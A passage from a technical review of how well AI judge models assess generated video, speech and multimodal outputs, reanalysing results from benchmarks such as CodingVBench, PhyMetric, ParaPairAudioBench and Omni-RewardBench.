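| Qwen3.8-27B, 24 frames | 2 (6.7%) | 8 |
| Executable checks | 28 (93.3%) | 10 |

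Neither the judge nor the checks raised a false alarm on any original. This suggests that the judge has a high threshold for reporting an error. It may have detected slight signs of error in some of the faulty videos and still answered that nothing was wrong. A graded score might have revealed this. The judge's balanced accuracy on the geometric errors is about 57% with 6 or 12 frames and 53% with 24.

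The checks had a large advantage over the judge. Chen and colleagues designed them to look for objects that overlap, jump or hover, the three geometric errors they planted. The checks also read exact positions, while the judge has to infer depth from flat pictures. Two objects can overlap on the side facing away from the camera, where no frame would show it. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the errors people could see in the same frames, so the judge's low score may partly reflect errors that were invisible. The checks also need the program, so they can't assess a video from a generator that produces pixels directly.

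Sparse sampling doesn't explain the misses well, since giving the judge four times as many frames did not help it find more geometric errors. In a clearer case, outside the 40, falling white cups pass straight through their neighbours in a scene written by GPT-6.1. The frames given to the judge show this happening, but it answered three times that there was no error, so sampling can't have caused that miss.

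One case can't show how often this happens. To measure that, people could mark which of the 30 geometric errors are visible in the supplied frames, and the researchers could count how many of those the judge missed. The results also come from a single open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They can't support Chen and colleagues' much broader claim that such errors "stay invisible to VLM judges" (VLM stands for vision-language model).

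### Videos that leave out the requested event

A video can obey physics and still omit what the prompt asked for. For the prompt "baby waking up", one generator produced a realistic video of a baby that stays asleep. An older automatic metric gave this video full marks for the action and gave zero to a simple animation in which the baby wakes and stretches. *CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judge models do better.

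The benchmark has 360 videos for 120 prompts. Two coding models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs that draw animations, and the generator MiniMax-H3 produced realistic videos. Three people watched each video in full and decided whether it showed everything the prompt asked for. They reached a verdict on 359 videos and rated 318 of them complete. The judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, saw eight frames of each video. The last two columns below are extra calculations from the published results.

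| Judge | Agreement with people | Incomplete videos rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.7% | 21 of 41 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.9% | 19 of 41 | 73% |
| Accepts everything | 88.6% | 0 of 41 | 50% |

A judge that accepted everything would get 88.6% agreement, so agreement above 90% is less impressive than it looks. Sol accepted 12 of MiniMax-H3's 32 incomplete videos and eight of the nine incomplete animations. One of the 12, made for the prompt "arranging flowers", shows recognizable tools and activity, but the people who watched the whole video decided that it didn't complete the request.

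The 32 videos are probably harder to judge than average. Zhu and colleagues chose the prompts partly by the older metric's scores, and 24 of the 32 videos had passed that metric. Many of them therefore show a familiar-looking scene without the event, which is the kind of video most likely to mislead a judge.

Zhu and colleagues also edited the animation programs to control what was wrong with a video. Each of fifty pairs contains a complete video and a copy that lacks something essential. In some copies the actor freezes, and in others the camera moves across a frozen actor, so there is motion without action. An arrow may fly normally but miss the target. The remaining copies swap left and right or run events backwards.

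Sol scored all 50 faulty copies below their originals, but it passed the original and failed the copy in only 45 pairs. Sonnet did so in 38. Sol did much better here than on naturally incomplete videos, perhaps partly because of the prompt. The prompt listed frozen actors, actions without contact, reversed positions and reversed camera movement as faults to look for, which closely matches the planted errors.

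Ten more pairs test only one kind of harmless change, a colour shift across the whole picture. Sonnet accepted both videos in all ten pairs, and Sol did in nine. In the tenth, which shows a sword fight, Sol rejected the original too because it detected no contact between the blades, so the colour shift didn't cause the mistake.

### How many frames a judge needs

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with one, four and eight frames. The table shows how often Sol got both videos in a pair right. Each row has only ten pairs, so one pair changes the score by ten percentage points.

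| Change | 1 frame | 4 frames | 8 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor frozen | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Camera moves across frozen actor | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Motion without the required contact | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Left and right swapped | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time reversed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Colours shifted (harmless) | 60% | 60% | 90% |

Overall agreement with people rose only from 91.1% with one frame to 92.7% with eight, even though Sol never got a time-reversed pair right with one frame. Agreement alone can therefore be misleading about how many frames a judge needs, which depends on the dimension. One frame is enough for left and right, while contact may need more than eight.

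The last row suggests that sparse frames can also make a judge reject good videos. Both videos in a colour-shifted pair are complete, so every failure means the judge rejected at least one complete video. The extra frames probably gave it evidence that the action happened. In the sword fight, eight frames may still have been too few. The animations last five seconds, so the frames are 0.7 seconds apart, and a clash of blades lasting 0.1 seconds would have about a 14% chance of appearing in any frame. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that contact can fall between frames and that they haven't separated this cause from how the judge interprets the frames.

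For the incomplete MiniMax-H3 videos, extra frames made little difference. Sol accepted 14 of the 32 with one frame and 12 with either four or eight. In *LongVQUBench* (2026), which tests how well models assess the quality of long videos, more frames did not consistently help most models either. But it used at most one frame per second, so even its densest samples could miss a brief fault. In *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026), a judge's average scores changed only slightly when the sampling rate fell from eight frames per second to two. This is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because a judge that missed brief errors at every rate would also have stable averages.

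Judges may also fail to use the order of the frames. *IsoVRBench* (2026) changes one property of a video at a time and finds that current video reward models (judges that supply scores for training) respond to what the frames contain but not to their order. Five existing benchmarks had not revealed this. Sol's perfect score on time-reversed videos shows that at least one general-purpose judge can use the order when its instructions mention reversal.

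Models may also make these errors because they describe what they expect to happen. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (the REVEAL study, 2026) gives the example of a candle video played backwards. The candle visibly rebuilds itself, but the model describes ordinary melting. Giving the model more frames of the reversed video might not change its description.

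### Specific questions about physics

If judges tend to describe what normally happens, it may help to ask them about one visible consequence at a time. *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has eight yes-or-no questions for each of 1,115 scenes, 8,920 in all. The scenes cover 50 kinds of physical event, such as melting, floating and collisions, and the questions span 12 dimensions, including motion, shape, number, material and cause. For example, in a scene where someone slices a tomato, the judge has to decide whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato comes apart.

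PhyMetric also chooses frames to suit the question. For a question about first contact, it selects frames from around the time contact should occur, and for one about the outcome, it selects later frames. This makes better use of a few frames than even spacing does, but it assumes that the generated event happens on schedule. If an apple falls a second early, the frames may show only an apple on the ground. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The judge also receives a short description of the relevant physical law, the expected sequence of events and common failures.

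To test whether the specific questions matter, the team replaced all eight with one generic question, whether the video correctly simulates the physical behaviour in the caption. These are the results on 100 scenes without the description of the physics:

| Judge | Accuracy, specific questions | Accuracy, generic question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.5% | 47.3% |
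| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 49.3% |

Accuracy falls to chance without specific questions, and Meng and colleagues conclude that such questions are necessary, but the drop follows almost entirely from the test's design. Each scene has four questions whose correct answer is yes and four whose correct answer is no. When judges are asked generically whether the video is plausible, their answers are marked against the same eight labels. A judge that gives the same answer all eight times therefore gets four right, so even a perfect judge of overall plausibility would score 50%. The actual results are slightly lower, probably because the frames differ from question to question, so a judge's answer can change within a scene.

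The comparison with human scores has the same problem. A scene gets four out of eight whichever verdict the judge gives, so its score can't reflect that verdict. A fairer test would have people label each video as plausible or implausible overall, then compare the generic answer with that label.

Accuracy on the specific questions is hard to interpret too, because the labels describe what a correct video should show rather than what the generated video shows. In one example, an apple should fall from a branch, and the question is whether its downward speed increases. The label is yes, but in the generated video the apple hovers. The judge correctly answered no, and PhyMetric counted the answer as wrong. That makes sense for PhyMetric's main purpose, which is to mark down the generator, but it rewards the wrong behaviour in a judge, since one that ignored the video and answered from a knowledge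 of physics could get every question right.

Human answers are a better check on the judge. Fifty people, shown only the videos, answered the same questions about the 100 scenes. When the judges were given specific questions and the description of the physics, the rank correlation between their scene scores and the human ones was 0.10 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.20 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.25 for GPT-5.4. Adding the description lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy against the labels from 73.9% to 72.3% but raised its correlation with the human scores from 0.22 to 0.25. Both changes would be expected if GPT-5.4 had noticed more of the generators' failures, but they are too small to be sure.

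## Pronunciation, emphasis and tone in generated speech

A judge can often grade speech from the words alone, just as a judge in PhyMetric could answer questions about a video from its knowledge of physics. If a voice assistant reads "My beloved dog passed away quietly in his sleep tonight" in a euphoric voice, a judge that in effect transcribes the recording and grades the text will find nothing wrong. Tone, pace, emphasis and the speaker's apparent age are paralinguistic, meaning that they lie in how someone speaks rather than in the words. To test whether a judge hears them, a benchmark needs examples that the judge can't grade correctly from the words alone.

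The traditional measure of synthetic speech is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a recording on a scale from 1 to 5. Listeners are expensive, so researchers have trained neural networks, called MOS predictors, to estimate the score from the sound. A predictor returns one or more numbers and can't follow instructions. An audio judge is a language model that accepts recordings, so researchers can prompt it to check one dimension, such as pronunciation.

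### Ten dimensions of natural speech

In August 2026, *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues) tested four MOS predictors and four audio judges. The team divided "naturalness" into ten dimensions and planted errors in short synthetic utterances. For pronunciation, GPT-5 altered the phonetic spelling that the speech generator reads, so that "seed" ended in a "b". A stray comma produced a pause in the wrong place ("I dropped my, keys"), and a setting in the generator produced the wrong emotion. For five dimensions, the team edited the audio directly, for example by fading from one speaker's voice to another's or inserting glitches.

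Three linguists then rated the clips, and the majority verdict became the label. They heard no error in 32% of the clips that were meant to contain one, including 21% of those meant to have wrong sounds and 48% of those meant to have changes of voice. If the labels came from the edits alone, judges would lose points for missing errors that the linguists didn't hear either.

The final set has 860 utterances, with equal numbers of good and bad ones for each dimension. Some of the good ones are edited clips that the linguists accepted, so they serve as examples of harmless changes. For speaking rate, the published counts imply that the team had tried to make at least 24 of the 64 good clips too fast or too slow.

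Bamgbose and colleagues measure detection with Kendall's tau, a correlation between an evaluator's scores and the linguists' labels. Zero means the scores say nothing about the error, and a negative value means the evaluator tends to rate the faulty clips higher. The two kinds of evaluator have different ceilings. A perfect yes-or-no judge would get 1, but a perfect predictor would get only about 0.71, because its scores vary among the good clips while the labels do not. The table shows two of the predictors' scores and the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also had the intended text:

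| Dimension | What counts as an error | UTMOSv2 | Audiobox, production quality | Gemini, asked about naturalness | Gemini, asked about this dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic accuracy | Wrong sound in a word | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Lexical stress | Stress on the wrong syllable | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Intonation | Pitch doesn't suit the sentence | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 | Same verdict every time |
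| Prosodic stress | Emphasis on the wrong word | 0.20 | −0.17 | 0.23 | Same verdict every time |
| Boundary placement | Words grouped wrongly | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Speech rate | Too fast or too slow | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Emotional appropriateness | Emotion doesn't fit the words | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Expressiveness | Too flat or too dramatic | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
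| Speaker consistency | Voice turns into another person's | 0.05 | −0.38 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Human plausibility | Sound no person could make | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Best possible | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

The predictors respond to damaged sound. Audiobox's 0.61 for human plausibility means it scored a clean clip above a glitchy one 92% of the time. But no predictor reliably detected wrong sounds, misplaced syllable stress or badly grouped words, presumably because these errors don't make a recording less clear. Some results were worse than chance. When the voice changed partway through a clip, Audiobox's production-quality score favoured the consistent clip only 23% of the time.

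This division partly matches how the team made the errors. The predictors did best on dimensions where the team had edited the audio, so they may have reacted to traces of the editing rather than to the error itself. This objection applies less to speaking rate, because at least part of that change came from the speech generator's own speed setting. Testing the predictors on mispronunciations made by editing the audio, or on odd intonation produced directly by a generator, would help show whether they detect the editing or the error.

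Gemini 3.5 Flash did better on words. Its detection of wrong sounds held up under all four prompts that Bamgbose and colleagues tried, as long as it had the text. Even its best result, 0.51, corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most 76%. Most of the other positive results for judges are less certain. The four prompts produced about 230 correlations across the four judges, so around a dozen would look statistically significant by chance even if the judges' scores were unrelated to the audio.

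Without the text, Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no sign of detecting word-level errors when prompted to judge only naturalness (−0.09 for wrong sounds and 0.08 for syllable stress). These figures rose to 0.40 and 0.44 when the prompt listed the ten dimensions but still required one overall verdict. The model could evidently detect such errors but didn't count them against naturalness until the prompt mentioned them.

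When asked for ten separate verdicts, two open models, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-2-Mini, gave every clip the same verdict in 37 of 40 combinations of model, dimension and text condition, nearly always that nothing was wrong. In FOCUS, by contrast, naming the aspects of an image made judges react more to everything, so a more specific prompt doesn't have a predictable effect on how strict a judge is.

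Low scores on intonation and expressiveness partly reflect uncertain labels. Agreement among the three linguists (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.47 for intonation and 0.46 for expressiveness, compared with 0.82 for lexical stress. However, the main patterns were the same on the 516 clips where all three agreed.

### Comparing two recordings on one dimension

*ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, June 2026) tests judges on 5,175 pairs of recordings of real people, covering style, speaking rate, emphasis, age and gender. The judge receives two clips and a target, such as whispering, stress on a particular word or an elderly speaker. It has to pick the clip that fits the target better, or call a tie if both fit or neither does. A tie is the right answer for 2,415 pairs.

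Six people judged 250 of the pairs for comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. Random guessing would get 50% on rate, which has no ties, and 33% on everything else.

| Dimension | People | Average of five judges | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People, winner / tie | Gemini 2.5 Flash, winner / tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 85.7 | 39.8 | 48.5 | 86.0 / 85.3 | 79.0 / 18.0 |
| Rate | 91.0 | 70.5 | 88.9 | no ties | no ties |
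| Emphasis | 85.7 | 41.2 | 49.7 | 95.3 / 76.0 | 82.3 / 19.3 |
| Age | 52.7 | 36.6 | 56.5 | 66.7 / 38.7 | 77.5 / 35.5 |
| Gender | 80.7 | 47.9 | 64.2 | 86.0 / 75.3 | 84.9 / 43.4 |
| Average | 79.2 | 47.2 | 61.5 | | |

The five judges scored 32 percentage points below people on average, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 18 points below. SpeechJudge-7B, an open model trained to judge overall naturalness, scored lowest at 33.8%, about the same as guessing. That training evidently did not teach it to compare these dimensions.

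Nearly all of the gap between Gemini and people comes from ties. On the four dimensions that have ties, Gemini averages 81% on pairs with a winner, against 84% for people, but only 29% on ties, against 69% for people. GPT-4o Audio recognized just 3.8% of the ties on style. Judges of images may avoid ties in the same way. Avoiding ties inflates a judge's score on pairs with a winner, because a judge that never calls a tie has only two options and would get half of those pairs right by guessing.

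Some missed ties may be more defensible than others. Neither clip in an emphasis tie stresses the target word, and a judge might still pick the one that comes slightly closer. People usually called these pairs ties, though, so for most of them the choice between a tie and a winner can't be very close.

People judged age correctly only about half the time and agreed poorly with each other. The correct answers come from labels in the source recordings, and a speaker may not sound the age on the label. Gemini's small lead over people on age is weak evidence that it would agree with listeners about how old a voice sounds.

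Speaking rate was the easiest dimension for every judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as good as people at choosing the clip with the right rate, whereas the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash barely detected an unsuitable rate in the single clips of *Beyond Naturalness*. A judge comparing two recordings of the same sentence only has to identify the faster one, while a judge given a single recording needs a standard for how fast the sentence should be.

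### Do the words mislead the judges?

In about half the pairs in ParaPairAudioBench, both clips use the same sentence, and in the rest the sentences differ. Gemini's accuracy on style was 83.8% when the sentences matched and 36.6% when they differed, while people scored about 86% in both cases. Jeon and colleagues conclude that judge models rely heavily on the text when they assess style.

The published figures suggest a simpler explanation. They imply that only about 360 of the 1,440 style pairs use the same words. SpeechJudge-7B judged 66% of those pairs correctly but under 2% of all style ties, so most of the 360 must have a winner. If all of them do, every style tie is among the pairs with different words, and the comparison mixes the effect of the words with the judges' tendency not to call ties.

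On that assumption, and counting only pairs with a winner, Gemini's accuracy would fall from 84% with the same words to about 74% with different ones, a drop of 10 points instead of 47. GPT-4o Audio's would rise from 66% to about 72%. Different words may still distract some judges, but this evidence is much weaker than it first appears.

The pattern reverses for emphasis, where Gemini scored 43.5% when the sentences were the same and 56.4% when they differed. Jeon and colleagues suggest that two readings of one sentence differ only in small local changes of pitch, loudness and length, whereas different sentences also differ in overall rhythm, which may make the stressed word stand out.

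### One conversation with two emotional histories

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tests whether judges can tell if an assistant's reply suits the way the user spoke. Its method, the counterfactual audit, keeps the user's words fixed and changes only the voice, so that a different reply is correct for each version. A judge that relies only on the words will choose the same reply both times and get one version wrong.

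In one item from August 2026, a user cheerfully asks for a cheap seafood restaurant, and the assistant can't find one. They then discuss a Chinese restaurant and a guest house. The user asks whether the guest house has clean bathrooms, gets a vague answer, and says that's all for now. The item has two versions. In the first, the user sounds frazzled once the seafood search fails. In the second, the user stays cheerful until the vague answer. One possible final reply apologizes for not finding a seafood restaurant, and the other for the unclear information about the bathrooms. Which apology fits depends only on when the user's voice changes.

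Miller and colleagues made 500 pairs of conversations like this one. A simpler set has 189 single sentences, each spoken with two different emotions, such as anger and sadness. A speech generator produced the voices. In the ordinary judging task, the judge hears one version and picks between two replies. In the matching task, it hears both versions and decides which reply belongs to which. Guessing would get 50% on either task. These are the results when the prompt told judges to focus on the user's tone or, for conversations, on when it changed:

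| Judge | Sentences, judging | Sentences, matching | Conversations, judging | Conversations, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| People (median) | 63% | not tested | 90% | not tested |

The Gemini models are much worse at judging than their matching scores suggest. One reason is that matching hides a general preference for one reply. Suppose a judge detects that one recording is angrier than the other but rates the more soothing reply higher for both. In the judging task, it picks that reply twice and is right once, so it scores 50%. In the matching task, it must assign a different reply to each recording, so it can score 100% by giving the soothing reply to the angrier one.

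Having two recordings to compare also helps, but not enough to explain the difference. In signal detection theory, a judge with no preference for either reply has an accuracy of Φ(d′/2) with one recording and Φ(d′/√2) with two, where Φ is the reverse of the z function used earlier. For Gemini 3 Pro on single sentences:

one recording: Φ(d′/2) = 65.3%, so d′ ≈ 0.79

two recordings: Φ(0.79/√2) ≈ 71%

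Its actual matching score was 91%. The other 20 points probably come from preferences that matching hides or, as Miller and colleagues suggest, from the model attending more to tone when it is given the same words twice. In practice, a judge hears only one version of what the user said, so the lower score is the relevant one.

### Hearing the emotion and choosing the reply

Miller and colleagues added two simpler tests on the same items to find out whether a judge that picks the wrong reply misidentified the emotion or identified it correctly and still chose badly. In one, the judge only names the emotion. In the other, it reads the transcript with the correct emotion written in, then picks a reply.

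On single sentences, GPT-4o chose the right reply 92.6% of the time when the emotion was given in text, but it identified the emotion from audio only 59.0% of the time, with two options to choose from. Its main problem is recognizing emotion in speech. Gemini 3 Pro identified the emotion in 76.5% of cases and chose the right reply from text in 96.6%, but scored only 65.3% on the full task. It failed the full task on 26% of the items where it passed both simpler tests. Miller and colleagues treat this as a failure to combine two skills the model has.

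Lucky guesses could account for part of that 26%. If Gemini 3 Pro guessed whenever it couldn't tell the emotion, about three in ten of its correct answers on the emotion test were luck, and those answers would give it no advantage on the full task. Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers gave each model its own written guesses about the emotion, errors included, along with the transcript and the text of the replies. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 74.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.1% to 78.4%. Both models are therefore less accurate when they have to listen and choose in one step, though part of the gain may come from reading the replies instead of hearing them.

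Judges have a different problem with conversations, where they struggle to work out which event upset the user. Gemini 3 Pro identified the user's emotion in 88.9% of turns, but even with every correct emotion written into the transcript, it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 52.3% of the time. Recognizing emotions more accurately would therefore not be enough on its own.

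The conversations are also a fairer test than the single sentences. The seven student volunteers scored between 54% and 72% on single sentences, so either the emotion or the best reply must often be unclear. The best judge did about as well as a typical person. On conversations, people scored between 88% and 94%, while every judge stayed close to 50%. People could read a transcript as they listened, but giving five of the judges the same transcript hardly changed their results.

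### Weak verdicts and accurate rankings

Judges that do poorly on single recordings can still rank whole speech systems much as people do. Manakul, Gan and colleagues reported both results in *AudioJudge* (July 2025). With a basic prompt, GPT-4o-Audio was right 46.0% of the time on whether two recordings pronounced a word the same way and 46.9% on which of two clips was faster. Guessing would get 50%, and people got 69.5% and 77.8% on the two tasks. When ranking whole systems, the best set-ups reached correlations with human preferences of 0.93 and 0.91, where 1 means the same order.

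Differences between the pairs may explain why the result on speed is much lower than GPT-4o Audio's 77.6% on rate in ParaPairAudioBench. Jeon and colleagues contrasted recordings with different rate labels, while Manakul and colleagues paired different utterances by the same speaker, whose speeds may be close. Clip order also strongly affected the model's judgments of speed. In 49.2% of cases, it called the second clip faster both before and after the researchers swapped the clips. Joining both clips into one audio file raised its accuracy to 66.0% on pronunciation but only 54.2% on speed.

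A judge may not be the best way to measure speaking speed. Manakul and colleagues calculated the correct answers by dividing the number of speech sounds by the length of the clip, which ordinary software can do. *SpeechCritic* (2026) notes that such measurements each cover one narrow property and don't produce a reasoned comparison, so researchers still want judges that can listen.

The contrast between verdicts and rankings is somewhat indirect because the two results come from different material. The correlation of 0.93 is for spoken versions of chatbot answers, where the judge was instructed to consider only the content. The 0.91 is for SpeakBench, where people compared 13 speech systems on both what they said and how they said it. An appendix allows a cleaner comparison by reporting both measures on the same 7,800 pairs of spoken chatbot answers. GPT-4o-Audio agreed with people on 55.6%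 of individual comparisons, with three possible verdicts, but its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.973.

Averaging produces this result when a judge's errors are random. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in a share w of comparisons, and the judge gives the same verdict as people in a share p. Leaving ties aside, the judge's win rate for A will be about:

judge's win rate = 0.5 + (2p − 1)(w − 0.5)

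If people prefer A 70% of the time and the judge is right 60% of the time, the formula gives A a win rate of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 54% under the judge. A's lead looks much smaller, but A still comes out ahead, and about 420 comparisons are enough to get the order right 95% of the time. If people prefer A only 55% of the time, A's win rate under the judge is 51%, and getting the order right 95% of the time takes about 6,800 comparisons.

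Systems are easiest to rank correctly when they differ widely. On SpeakBench, human win rates ran from 12% to 80%. The judge placed the strongest and weakest systems correctly but made larger errors where systems were close. It ranked people's third-place system sixth and their seventh-place system third. Errors this large are possible even with a correlation of 0.91, and they would matter to anyone choosing between those two systems.

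The formula also implies that a judge that perceives speech poorly will make systems look more alike than they are. *What Comes Next?* (2026) reports that scores from three speech judges varied less between systems than the corresponding scores for text and images. One possible explanation it gives is that the judges couldn't distinguish fine differences in emotion and delivery.

### When averaging misleads

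Averaging removes random errors but keeps any error that consistently favours one system. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* identifies several such biases in speech judges. All five judges that compared pairs preferred the louder of two clips that differed only by 6 decibels in volume. With ties counted as half, they chose the more richly worded of two sentences with the same meaning 71% of the time, compared with 55% for listeners. They chose a happy delivery over a neutral one 53% of the time, compared with 41% for listeners. A system that always sounds cheerful would gain from this bias no matter how many comparisons a test included. The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict, so reading them would not reveal the problem.

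A study of text judges from November 2026 shows how much rankings can vary between judges with low agreement on single items. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 comparisons between nine chatbots, each with one person's vote. Agreement on single comparisons is given as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement on single comparisons | Correlation with the human ranking |
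|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.967 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.967 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.783 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.783 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.217 |

All five judges agree poorly with individual votes, partly because one person's vote is unreliable, but two of them rank the chatbots almost exactly as people do, while one judge's ranking barely matches the human one. More verdicts would not necessarily improve the weakest judge's ranking. For 16 of the 23 pairs of chatbots where people had a clear preference, Luna did not settle on the human choice with samples of up to 100 verdicts, because its average was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it. Han and Kim also found that every judge's ranking was compatible with purely random errors. A ranking of only nine systems can't show whether a judge's mistakes are random or biased.

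Rankings are also a weak test of whether a judge can assess a single dimension. A system with better answers may also have a better voice, so a judge that uses only the words could still rank the systems roughly correctly on tone. The high correlations on SpeakBench don't rule this out, because they are for overall preference. A stricter test would include systems with good answers but poor voices, and vice versa.

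Benchmark designers still use rankings to validate their judges. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), which tests how well speech systems handle paralinguistic features, compared its judge with people on 416 pairs of responses. The judge's ranking of the systems had a correlation with the human ranking of 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. This supports using the judge to rank those systems, but not to filter individual recordings or supply training rewards, where each verdict matters on its own.

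## Benchmarks that span text, image, video and audio

A judge may score 80% on an image benchmark and 60% on a speech benchmark even if it assesses both equally well, because the benchmarks may use different prompts, raters and permitted verdicts, and one may pair outputs that are more alike. A shared benchmark can keep the procedure the same for every medium, so researchers can see whether judges that do well on images also do well on sound, and whether training a judge on one medium improves or worsens its performance on another. A lower score on sound is still hard to interpret, though, because the items differ in difficulty.

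### A criterion written for each pair

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, October 2025) introduced Omni-RewardBench, a benchmark of 3,725 items across nine tasks. In four tasks, the outputs are written answers to questions about text, an image, a video or a sound recording. In the other five, they are generated images, videos, sounds or 3D objects, or edited images. Each item consists of a request, two outputs, a criterion and a human verdict on which output meets the criterion better, with ties allowed.

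People wrote each criterion here as free text for a particular pair of outputs, whereas Multi-Crit used fixed lists of five. For two generated 3D swords, one criterion is that the parts should connect as they would in a real weapon. The same pair can appear several times with different criteria.

Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. Their guidelines required them to examine both outputs before describing aspects on which the two could be compared, so the criteria tend to concern differences that an annotator had already noticed. A user who chooses a criterion before seeing the outputs would probably find more pairs that do not differ on it. The team discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed.

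The better edit can depend on the criterion, as in one item where the request is to replace the coffee in a picture with beer. By GPT-4o's description, edit A turns the cup into a single glass of beer and keeps its surroundings, while edit B shows several foaming glasses and also changes a cupcake. The criterion is only whether there is a clearly recognizable cup of beer where the coffee was, with the right foam and colour. People preferred B. GPT-4o found recognizable beer in both edits and chose A because it kept closer to the original request. That would be a good reason if the criterion were leaving the rest of the picture alone, but the judge's instructions were to ignore everything except the stated criterion.

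To measure how much such conflicts matter, Jin and colleagues first asked judges for a preference without giving a criterion. They then compared the judges' accuracy with the criterion on items where this preference matched the human verdict and items where it didn't. Accuracy was lower on the conflicting items, by an average of 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judges' own preferences may not explain the whole drop. A judge that misperceives a picture will tend to be wrong with or without a criterion, so the conflicting group also includes the items that are hardest to perceive.

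### Accuracy by task

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on pairs with a winner, so random guessing would score 50% on every task. Omni-RewardModel-BT is a judge that Jin and colleagues trained from a small open model, MiniCPM-o 2.6. Newer models have since replaced the three commercial ones.

| Output to be judged | Items, including ties | Models that made the outputs | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Omni-RewardModel-BT |
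|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a text request | 417 | 15 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 85.8 |
| Answer about an image | 528 | 19 | 75.6 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 72.8 |
| Answer about a video | 443 | 4 | 77.1 | 75.3 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| Answer about a sound | 357 | 2 | 71.0 | 68.0 | not tested | 75.4 |
| Generated image | 509 | 27 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| Generated video | 529 | 8 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
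| Generated sound | 411 | 1 | 53.3 | 60.9 | not tested | 66.4 |
| Generated 3D object | 302 | 1 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| Edited image | 229 | 10 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 72.5 | 65.7 |

Judges score lowest on generated sound. The audio version of GPT-4o scores 53.3%, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Part of the reason may be that the paired clips are unusually alike, since all the sounds come from one generator, Tango. That can't be the whole reason, because the 3D objects also come from a single generator and judges do well on them. Testing people on the same pairs under the same conditions would help show whether the judges assess sound poorly or the clips barely differ.

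Jin and colleagues list 3D objects among the tasks that judges handle notably worse. This is true on average across all the models they tested, but the three commercial judges in the table score higher on 3D objects than on generated images. The benchmark presents each object as pictures from several angles, so judges don't need a new kind of input.

HPSv2, an older scorer trained on people's overall preferences between images, has the best score on generated images, 73.7%. This suggests that, as on Multi-Crit's open-ended tasks, a judge can do well here from an overall impression, without assessing each criterion. HPSv2 may also have had an advantage, because some of the images come from the dataset published alongside it.

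Each pair of generated images has 7.6 criteria on average. If that average holds for the final set, the 509 items come from only about 67 image pairs, so a judge that misperceives one image can get several items wrong.

The overall scores are even harder to compare, because each judge's average covers only the tasks it can do. With ties included, Jin and colleagues report 66.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest of any model, and 64.6% for GPT-4o, but only GPT-4o's average includes the two sound tasks. On the seven tasks that both judges did, GPT-4o averages 67.8%, which puts it ahead of Claude. Without ties, Claude leads on those seven tasks by 76.7% to 76.3%. The two judges are therefore about equally good on the tasks they share, and the reported gap is mostly due to the sound tasks in GPT-4o's average.

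The published percentages imply that 441 of the 3,725 items are ties, but the share varies by task, from under 4% for generated sounds to almost 19% for answers about images. A judge that never called a tie could therefore score at most 96% on those sounds and 81% on those answers. GPT-4o correctly judged 2,390 of the 3,284 pairs with a winner. When Jin and colleagues added the ties and allowed a tie as a verdict, its number of correct verdicts fell slightly, to 2,386, despite the 441 extra items. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it permitted ties but told judges to avoid them and be decisive.

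### Chance levels in an earlier benchmark

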